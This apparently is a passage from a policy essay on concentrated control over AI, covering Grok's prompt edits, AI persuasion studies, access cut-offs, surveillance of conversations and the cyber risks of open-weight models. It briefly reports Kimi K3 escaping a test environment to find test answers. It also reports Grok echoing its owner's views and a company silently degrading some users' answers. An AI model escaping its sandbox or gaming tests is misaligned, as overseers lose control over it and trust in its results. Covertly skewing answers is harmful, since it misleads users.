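### Variety from a single supplier

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether variety needs many suppliers. In the hiring example, the company that sells the algorithm could instead run two independent evaluators and send each firm the results of one. The firms would then find the outstanding candidate 84% of the time, as they did with their own staff. A supplier that combined its evaluators' information might do better still. In the paper's simulations, a shared tool that combined many algorithms performed best, separate algorithms came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm was somewhat further behind.

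A hospital that worries only about wrong diagnoses might therefore prefer one company that runs several different models to several companies whose models are alike. The hospital would have to test whether the models really differ, since the company could save money by running one model under several names. The company would also control all the models.

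## What control over a widely used model allows its owner to do

The owner of a widely used model can shape its answers, decide who may use it and see what people do with it. Companies already do all three, so people who consider concentrated control the more immediate danger can cite real cases. The harm in those cases depended largely on whether users could switch to another model and whether they knew they had a reason to.

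### Changing the answers

An owner can change a model's answers most quickly by editing its system prompt, the instructions that the owner adds to every conversation. Further training takes longer but changes the model more deeply, because it alters the weights. If a system prompt is published or leaked, anyone can read the instructions, but nobody can read retrained weights as text.

The best-documented case is Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network, X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes several incidents from 2025. In February, users who asked Grok to show its reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer said that an employee had made the change without Musk's involvement and that the company reversed it once users pointed it out.

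In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or taxes. xAI said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

In early July, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Days later, Grok posted praise of Hitler. Experts who spoke to Czopek thought its instructions and training material were probably to blame. xAI said, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, that an update had accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.

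In other episodes, Grok moved closer to Musk's own opinions. When it named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to fix the answer by morning. The new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). xAI admitted, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that when people asked Grok 4 what it thought, it searched for what the company or Musk had said and aligned itself with that. In tests by the news agency AFP, published by SpaceDaily, Grok consulted Musk's posts only on certain questions.

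Musk could change what Grok told all its users overnight, but he could not move every answer in the direction he wanted. The New York Times tried to measure the overall effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData (2025).

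Rival assistants limited the harm, since anyone who distrusted an answer could ask ChatGPT or Claude the same question. They did less to protect people who had never chosen Grok. Grok posts many of its replies in public threads on X, where everyone following the discussion sees them, so one user switching to another assistant does not protect the other readers.

These changes were also easy to catch because they were clumsy. A reply about baseball that turns to genocide is obviously odd, but nobody may notice if a model leaves out an awkward fact about a company. Published prompts help only if they are complete, and Willison noticed that some of the wording xAI blamed for the July posts was missing from the prompts it had published. The known cases therefore cannot show how often owners change answers without anyone noticing.

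Governments can also shape answers by pressuring developers. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that met his order's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The Chinese rule reaches much further because it covers the assistants that the public uses. A user in China gains little by switching from one domestic model to another when the same rule binds every developer. The formula *p*ⁿ, for the chance that all *n* developers give in to a censor, holds only if each decides independently. If one law binds them all, the chance is about the same for twenty developers as for one. On subjects that a state cares about, the number of countries the models come from matters more than the number of companies.

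### AI against champion debaters

Control over answers is more dangerous if the answers change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in text with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They did not know whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

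The human debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing, 43 of them returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

| Human persuaders | Change in views, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
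|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. So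 a public that gets much of its political information from AI depends on the developers for accuracy, because it can't easily check for itself.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

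In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The difference in donations had also disappeared.

Earlier experiments during real campaigns found similar but smaller effects. A chatbot moved Trump's supporters almost 4 points on a 100-point scale towards Kamala Harris before the 2024 election, and chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points in Canada and Poland, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). In experiments with 19,145 people, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that Claude models were the most persuasive of those tested and that Grok, whose owner has interfered most visibly with his model's politics, was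 the least.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich campaigns and governments might get better models than their opponents. And even if both sides in a referendum use the same model, its owner can influence the outcome by deciding which positions it will argue for. A rival model that argued for the other side would remove this power. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with better-funded opponents.

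### Eight weeks of covert argument

Unlike a campaign, the owner of a popular assistant already has people's attention. The fear is that the owner could steer them a little in every conversation without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

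| Treatment | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

An owner can therefore persuade users by having the model argue openly, but users can see this and leave. Covert argument may keep them but hardly changes their views, partly because the model has to wait until somebody brings up the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an open debate.

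The true gap may be smaller than 21 to 1, because the open conversation came at the end and its effect had little time to fade. If it faded as much as the AI's effect did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, about 3 of the 21 points would remain after several months. This is only a rough estimate, since the two studies measured different things.

One point is not always negligible either. Suppose a country is about to vote on the policy, and the owner of an assistant favours one side. The change in the result would be roughly

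(share of voters who use the assistant) × (share of those who disagree with the owner) × (effect on each).

If every voter uses the assistant, half of them disagree with its owner, and quiet steering shifts that half's vote by 1 point, the overall result moves by half a point (100% × 50% × 1 point). That would be enough to turn a 49.8% to 50.2% defeat into a victory. An owner whose assistant is used by a fifth of voters could move the result by only a tenth of a point, and the owners of other assistants might push the other way. On these figures, quiet steering could decide only very close votes, and a monopolist could decide more of them than a company with rivals could.

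The experiment covered one policy for two months. An owner could steer opinion on hundreds of subjects for years, or influence which subjects people think about at all. Nobody has tested whether such effects accumulate, though the experiment gives some reason to doubt it, since eight weeks of repetition had so little effect.

Elections provide further evidence that persuasion is harder outside an experiment. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the 2026 American midterm elections and found almost none. One campaign sent voters text messages from AI chatbots, and only 1.7% of them replied. Of those, 10% to 20% kept talking for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand people contacted. Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending, yet polls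 in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points.

The election result is weak evidence, because advertisements differ from conversations and many other things influence voters. The replies to the text messages are more informative, but they show how hard it is for an outsider to start a conversation, whereas people start conversations with their own assistants every day. Tadepalli excludes the case in which an AI controls a platform, which is closer to an owner's position. The eight-week experiment is therefore the better guide to what an owner could do.

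Owners may find it easier to steer purchases, because people go to an assistant wanting a recommendation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or an AI agent. The researchers had marked some of the books for promotion without telling the participants. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this work as evidence that AI can persuade people to buy things. If an owner took money to favour a certain bank, users would raise the subject themselves just when they were ready to choose one.

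### Deciding who gets access

The owner of a closed model can refuse someone an account, suspend an existing one or end a single conversation, under conditions set in its terms of service. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls this private governance, because the company writes these terms itself and can use them to decide what research people may do with a model and how long it keeps their data. He thinks the risk to people's rights is greatest when a service is important to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them.

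This test separates trivial cases from serious ones. TechRadar's *Stop swearing at ChatGPT* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its Claude models. Anthropic enforces the rule mainly by ending conversations and says it applies only in extreme cases. One company has set a rule for a very large number of people, but the rule is public, and anyone who dislikes it can switch to another assistant within a minute.

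Anthropic's earlier policy of silently giving worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems affected far fewer people but was more serious. Competition protects customers only if they can tell they are getting bad service. Someone who gets a poor answer with no explanation may blame the question, or conclude that the model is not very good at the task.

Mythos was publicly restricted to selected companies because a tool that helps engineers find flaws in their company's software can also help a thief find them. Switching to another model did little to help companies without access. They could look for flaws with a weaker model, or wait for a competitor to build one as good. If the leading laboratories are only a few months apart, the wait may be short, though the companies' software could stay exposed in the meantime. A competitor that caught up might also restrict its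 model for the same reason. The two refusals would then be no more independent than two models trained on the same data.

In June 2026, the US government made one company, Anthropic, cut off foreign nationals. A firm in Paris could have moved its work to OpenAI or Google, but both are also American, and the government could have sent them the same order the following week. The firm would have been safer with a supplier outside the United States, or with an open-weight model it had already downloaded.

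A cut-off does more harm the longer it takes to replace the supplier. Someone who asks an assistant for recipes can switch the same evening, unless the assistant is an agent that holds years of their records. Marciniak points out that an organisation may have adapted its data, security procedures and staff training to one company's products. Suppose a hospital would need thirteen weeks to move its record-keeping to another model and test it. If its supplier gives a week's notice, the hospital has no working model for its records for twelve weeks, however many other suppliers there are. It can shorten the gap by keeping a second model tested and ready, but it has to pay for both.

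The law offers limited help to a European who loses an account. Marciniak notes that the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. It does not let customers challenge every decision by a private company, so they have to rely on more specific laws, such as those on consumer rights, data protection and digital markets.

### Seeing what people ask

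Every question to a closed model passes through its owner's systems, and the owner can store it. Since 2024, OpenAI has shown what a company can learn this way by publishing reports on propaganda operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli writes that none of the five operations in the first report reached much of an audience, and that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

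Companies other than those that run the models can also study conversations. According to TechRadar, the AI platform Searchable analyzed more than 8 million messages that Americans sent to AI tools over a year. Searchable found that men swore at chatbots a third more than women did, and that people aged 35 to 44 swore the most. To do that, it must have been able to link messages to their writers' sex and age.

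Stored conversations can also help an owner get better at shaping answers. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts, partly because they often contain personal data and partly because records of which conversations changed people's minds could help someone train a more persuasive model. The owner of a popular assistant has far more conversations than these researchers, but it seldom knows how a user's political views changed afterwards. It can more easily find out what a user bought, especially if its agent made the purchase. An owner could therefore improve its commercial steering by trial and error more easily than its political steering.

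Employers may monitor workers with tools that an AI developer supplies. Marciniak warns that AI tools can raise workers' output while exposing them to closer surveillance and harder targets, and that a small group of suppliers could standardise the way many employers measure performance. A worker who changed jobs to escape such a system might find the same one at the next company.

Competition among models protects users' access to AI better than it protects their privacy. Someone who stops using an assistant gives it no new information, but its owner may still have years of old conversations. Dividing questions among assistants from five companies prevents any one company from seeing everything, but leaves data that could be stolen from any of the five. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers avoid both problems, if they can afford the hardware.

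A company can read conversations without changing anything users would notice, so harm from this power is hard to document. Most people probably welcome OpenAI's use of it to expose covert propaganda. But a company can also use it to find journalists among its users who are investigating the company, without their knowledge.

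## Whether openly released models help attackers or defenders more

When a newspaper runs an open-weight model on its own computers, nobody else can change the model's answers, cut the newspaper off or read its reporters' questions. The model's owner also can't do these things to stop a criminal who downloads it. This makes open release both the surest way to spread control over AI and the most disputed.

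The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, concludes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that openly releasing a model with dangerous capabilities creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards when somebody finds a weakness, ban users and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses all these options. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards and pass on copies, and nobody can monitor a copy on a private machine.

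A developer can later reverse a decision to keep a model closed, but not a decision to publish its weights. This is a reason to wait when in doubt, but it does not settle how long to wait or how much doubt justifies waiting. AISI also accepts that open weights have benefits. They make users more independent and allow safety research that requires access to the weights, including some of AISI's own.

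### Whom an owner can stop

In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian (2026), says he thinks the power to revoke access is worth much less than it sounds. He points out that this power comes from a company's contract with its customers, not from the model itself, so it binds only those customers. He argues that the people Amodei fears were never among them. Most of the laboratories that publish frontier-class weights are also outside the US government's reach, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, already hosts two million open models.

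But some of the people Amodei fears have been Anthropic's own customers. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that Chinese state hackers were using Claude to attack around 30 companies and government agencies, according to SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025). Over the next ten days it banned the accounts it identified, warned victims and worked with the authorities. The hackers still succeeded against a small number of targets, which supports another common reply, that people misuse closed models too. Naam says many current attacks rely on closed commercial models rather than open ones. Even so, if the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer could not have detected them or cut off their access.

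Krikorian is right that no American rule can recall the two million models already on Hugging Face. The case for restraint therefore concerns new models and depends on how much each one adds to what attackers can already download. A model slightly worse than the best open one adds almost nothing. If several developers are about to publish equally capable weights, one of them holding back also achieves little, because the developer most willing to publish decides for all of them, as in the unilateralist's curse.

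He also observes that one developer could use an open model to build a scam-calling operation while another uses the same model to build a nurse-advice line. The software around the model determines what it can access and do, so he thinks the debate about releasing models focuses on the wrong thing. His argument is strongest for harms like fraud, where the police can catch the scammers afterwards and a court can order compensation, and much weaker for harms that nobody can undo.

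### The defender's argument

Naam calls wide access the best way to give defenders the tools to secure their own systems. He thinks defence has the long-run advantage in software, but he expects break-ins to get worse first because attackers adapt faster. It is reasonable to expect the long-run advantage because a program has a limited number of flaws, and repairing one stops every future attacker from using it.

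Some evidence comes from a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that by August 2025, AI systems from seven teams had found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and repaired 43, or 61% of the total, at about $152 a fix. If each scan independently repaired 61% of the remaining flaws, three scans would leave about 6%.

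Scans with similar models would not be independent, because the models share blind spots. But this might help the defender, since an attacker using the same model will probably miss the same flaws. An attacker with a better or merely different model is more dangerous.

Four of the teams' systems were free for anyone to use by the end of the competition. But Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI had given the teams credits to use their models, so the result is better evidence for wide access to AI than for open weights. A clearer case for open weights came in July 2026, when OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off the attack, though it took considerable effort. A victim can run such models without sending its security records to an outside supplier, which is especially useful when a supplier's models are carrying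 out the attack.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model's hacking skills for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One of the tests simulated a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, according to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 completed it in 1 of 10. So an ability that no model had demonstrated before April was available for anyone to download by the end of July, despite Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos.

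The gap was wider on a harder test of 41 tasks based on flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. TechInformed reports that the strongest American models could run code of an attacker's choosing in 20 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 could do so in none. The testers had disabled the American models' safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so an attacker would have had little need to remove them.

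Open models also tend to be cheaper to run. In AISI's earlier tests, one run of the simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it 71 times for the price of one run with Claude.

Low cost seems to matter a good deal in practice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers exploited old weaknesses and could do nothing that ordinary attackers cannot, but their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. These reports do not establish whether open or closed models contributed more. In November, for example, an attack disrupted Britain's benefits department. The prime minister said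 it appeared to involve AI, but the government has not named the tools.

Openly released models can't be recalled, which is also a problem when nobody intends harm. In August, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and searched the internet for the answers to the test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The owner of a closed model can correct behaviour like this for every user at once. Moonshot can correct it in the next version, but people who have downloaded the old one may keep using it.

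### Removing hacking from the training data

If users can remove a model's safeguards, its developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had become steadily better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in its general training data and security exercises in its reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept ordinary programming.

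The company then compared the models on its own test, in which they had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The score rose by 47.7 points from one version to the next and would have risen by 57.2 without filtering, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the increase. Breaking into software depends largely on programming skill, so a developer can hardly remove a model's ability to do it while keeping the model good at programming.

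The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. For an attacker who had to exploit five particular flaws in a row, this would lower the chance of success from 61% to 35%, assuming the attempts were independent. It makes little difference to an attacker who can choose among many flaws and needs only one to work.

DeepSeek's model also limited the benefit of Moonshot's decision not to publish the uncut version of its model. Attackers could already download DeepSeek's, which solved 85.7% of the tasks, so the uncut version would have raised the best score available to them by only 4.8 points.

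Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company says that Kimi K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open models help organisations secure old software that seldom gets a security review.

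The rule compares what models can do, but attackers care about what they can get a model to do for them. A closed model might be better at hacking but refuse most requests to hack, and its owner might report the people who ask. A slightly less skilled open model could then be much more useful to a criminal. Moonshot can therefore follow its rule and still raise the highest level of hacking ability available without supervision.

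Filtering might work better in biology. A model can be an excellent programmer or tutor without detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous, so a developer could remove that knowledge with less harm to the model's other abilities. Filtering would still make the model less useful to vaccine researchers, and a sufficiently capable model might work out some of the missing information by reasoning.

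### What open models may soon do

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a much harder test. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. The network has strong security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI told the models only what to take control of. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

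Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. To crack the range, the models carried out original security research and built their own tools.

The simulated company was an easier target than a well-run real one. It had automated protection but no staff watching for intruders, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

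AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the result may overstate what attackers could do with the public versions, which refuse many requests and whose use OpenAI monitors. It is closer to what they could do with an open model of equal skill, because anyone could run one with its safeguards similarly disabled. Attackers would still have to get into the network and avoid the people defending it.

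Haigh expects open models to have comparable skills during 2027, since they trail the frontier by four to six months. Counting from the December report, that means roughly April to June. He advises organisations to repair flaws within hours instead of days, and to disconnect any internet-facing system they cannot repair or monitor. Most of this would be good advice even if no more open models were released, but the expected releases limit how long organisations have to follow it.

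### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, defenders got practice in dealing with flaws found with AI in PHP, the programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In early August, researchers at the security firm Calif had found a way to take over web servers, partly by using frontier AI through an OpenAI programme. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that OpenAI and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, later found the same flaws independently with AI. PHP's maintainers had known about an underlying weakness for two years but had not seen it as urgent. Experts had thought it too complicated to exploit, and a Wiz researcher said no human attacker could have done so.

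The maintainers published repairs on 21 October, about eleven weeks after Calif's discovery. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that distributors of the Linux operating system had received them in advance. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, switched on protection about nine hours before the announcement. Even so, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the repairs came out. Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes after the announcement, and later millions. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution.

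Amazon's security team said attackers were exploiting the flaws widely, but the PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack by 24 October.

OpenAI said that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Three groups found the same flaws within weeks of each other, so attackers with equally good models could probably have found them too. If an open model had been that capable in August, attackers would have had up to eleven weeks to use the flaws against servers that nobody could yet repair. The case therefore supports giving defenders a head start, which immediate open release would have removed.

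It also supports Naam's argument, because many of the people who had to act worked outside the frontier laboratories. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. About 73% of PHP installations were running versions that no longer received regular fixes. A head start for a few large companies does not help these sites unless someone passes the benefits on.

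### Software and pathogens

How much a head start is worth depends on how quickly people can protect themselves. Suppose that defenders get a new capability *L* weeks before attackers do. They need *d* weeks to develop a remedy, the number still waiting for it then halves every *h* weeks, and a share *u* never receives it. If *L* is longer than *d*, the share still unprotected when attackers catch up is

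*u* + (1 − *u*) × 2^(−(*L* − *d*)/*h*).

If *L* is shorter than *d*, nobody is protected. The table gives results for three invented cases. The second uses the eleven-week figure from PHP, and the third allows 48 weeks for a vaccine because the first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published.

| Case | *d* | *h* | *u* | Unprotected after 17 weeks (4 months) | Unprotected after 52 weeks |
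|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-maintained software | 1 | 1 | 0% | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |
| Old web software | 11 | 1 | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| New pathogen | 48 | 12 | 20% | 100% | 83% |

A four-month head start gives defenders plenty of time to repair well-maintained software. For old web software, waiting another eight months protects hardly any more sites, because the remaining ones have no one to install the repair. Replacing those sites or taking them offline would do more good than delaying a model's release. Against a new pathogen, a four-month head start achieves nothing, and even a year achieves little.

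The pathogen case may be worse than it appears in the table, which assumes that scientists know from the first day which pathogen to prepare for. But an attacker needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill as well as information, so access to a capable model is not enough to cause an outbreak. Governments can also prepare for pathogens that nobody has seen, for instance by cleaning indoor air and building vaccine factories, but this takes years.

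Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned on 5 December that rogue actors might use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons. "A model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere," she said, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. She was describing emerging risks, not past attacks, so there is much less experience to draw on than for hacking. But the difference in recovery time between biological attacks and hacks is reason enough to set a stricter standard for a model's knowledge of biology than for its ability to find flaws in software.

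### Delay before release

A developer can release a model in stages rather than publish its weights at once or never publish them. It might let government testers try the model first, then selected defenders, then everyone through its own service, and publish the weights last. The developer can still correct a mistake until it publishes the weights.

Moonshot already does a short version of this. It offered Kimi K3 as a service for eleven days before publishing the weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve. The two governments' institutes had time to test Kimi K3 in those eleven days, but because of how Moonshot hosted it, they could run only some of their tests, and their estimate of its overall skill was uncertain. Organisations had far too little time to find and repair the flaws that the model could exploit.

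Even without a rule, the lag between closed and open models gives defenders more time than this. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI calls the gap a window in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can prepare. Moonshot claims that its own model is three months behind, and even that would have been enough time to finish the PHP repairs, with about two weeks left to install them.

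That window benefits only people who can use the closed model or who receive repairs from someone who can. When Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies, everyone else had to hope that those companies would look for flaws in software they all used. If a laboratory keeps its best model to itself, other defenders gain no time to prepare with it. So restricting a model protects people best when the group with access includes small teams like PHP's.

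A three-month delay rule would not currently affect users of open models, since these models are usually more than three months behind closed ones. A one-year delay, which would still be short for biology, could put them at a serious disadvantage. If AI capability doubles every six months, a year's delay leaves open models behind by a factor of four. If it doubles every month, the factor is about 4,000, and a rule meant to prevent misuse would help give closed laboratories the kind of lead that makes domination possible. Removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model and releasing the rest after a short delay would avoid most of this disadvantage, provided that filtering works much better for biology than it did for hacking.

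## What preserving many developers would take, and what it costs

Publishing a model's weights spreads control over that model, but it does not fund the next one or give a small developer the chips to train it. There are several other proposals for keeping many developers in business, but most apply to only part of the industry, and safety rules could offset some of their benefits.

### Competition law

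Competition authorities can block a merger, stop a dominant company from favouring its own products or, in extreme cases, split a company up. Von Thun wants them to stop the largest companies from favouring their own agents. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues for openness at three bottlenecks: data, computing power and models. For computing power, this could mean requiring a cloud company to rent machines to rival developers on the same terms it gives its own developers.

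Competition law can apply to cloud services, models and agents, but companies can become dependent on each other without merging. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and receives a share of its revenue until 2030, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. An authority that examined only complete takeovers would miss ties like these.

Enforcement has drawbacks too. If a start-up is failing and a large rival is the only bidder, blocking the sale may force it to close. Investors who can't count on selling to a large company may put less money into new start-ups. Goldstein and Salib would leave the market alone for now, since they think some market power funds innovation.

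Competition law is weakest at the chip layer, where concentration is highest. American authorities can pursue foreign companies whose conduct harms American buyers, but ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese, and the authorities could hardly break up either one without its own government's help. A company also does not break the law merely by being the only one that can do the work, and no court ruling can produce a second maker of lithography machines. A second supplier would need years of investment, probably with public money. Competition law also offers no remedy when a government causes the shortage, as China did when it banned gallium exports.

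### Leaving an agent

Von Thun also wants laws that make it easy to switch between personal agents. These laws would need to make the company that owns the old agent hand over the user's records in a form that a new agent can read. They would also need to require interoperability, so that companies that own email, calendar and messaging services must let the new agent work with those services. Without interoperability, people could leave their agent but might find the new one useless.

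Switching is worthwhile when

*c* < *bL*,

where *c* is the hours it takes, *b* is the hours the new agent saves each month, and *L* is the number of months it stays ahead. In the earlier example, an agent that saves half an hour a month for four months is worth two hours of effort. A transfer duty would therefore have to cut the ten hours of switching to less than two. If leads shrank to one month, it would have to cut them to less than half an hour, so closer competition between models calls for a stricter duty.

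The main drawback is weaker security. A thief could also use a channel that gives a new agent everything the old one knew, and would only have to trick the user into approving one request. Transferring the records but making the user grant access to the bank and email again would be safer, though the user would lose some of the time saved. The records also contain other people's messages. Small companies would struggle with the engineering unless the duty covered only the largest agents.

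These duties apply only to the top layer, so a user might choose among five agents that all run on the same model. A common standard for connecting software to models could help at the model layer below. Brookings gives the example of OpenAI changing how applications connect to GPT-3.5, which left hundreds of them facing costly migrations.

Von Thun would also ban invasive surveillance and require agents to act in their users' interests. That would protect people who never switch.

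### Publicly owned models

In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier proposes that the US government fund models as a public service, alongside those of private companies. He compares this to roads and the postal service. Companies would have to match the public model's price, quality and ethical standards or risk losing customers. An accountable agency would decide openly whether to train on copyrighted works, how to allocate scarce computing power, and how to license sensitive uses such as policing. The proposal covers the cloud layer as well as the model layer, because it includes public computing infrastructure.

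Switzerland already has a public model, Apertus. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, along with its weights, training data and methods. The largest version has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is less than a tenth of the size of Kimi K3, so a hospital could run it on one server. But Apertus was not a frontier model, and a public model limits companies' prices only for work it does well enough.

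Staying close to the frontier would be expensive. Suppose a frontier training run costs $3 billion. If the cost of matching it halves every eight months, a public laboratory that matched it a year later would pay about $1.1 billion, and would need a similar amount for each new generation.

The other difficulty is that a government would own the model, so a president could press the agency to change the model's answers. nonplus considers heads of government more dangerous than the leaders of companies. Schneier accepts that a public option also needs stronger democratic institutions. Publishing the weights would help, since users could keep an old version if they distrusted a new one.

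### Training one model together

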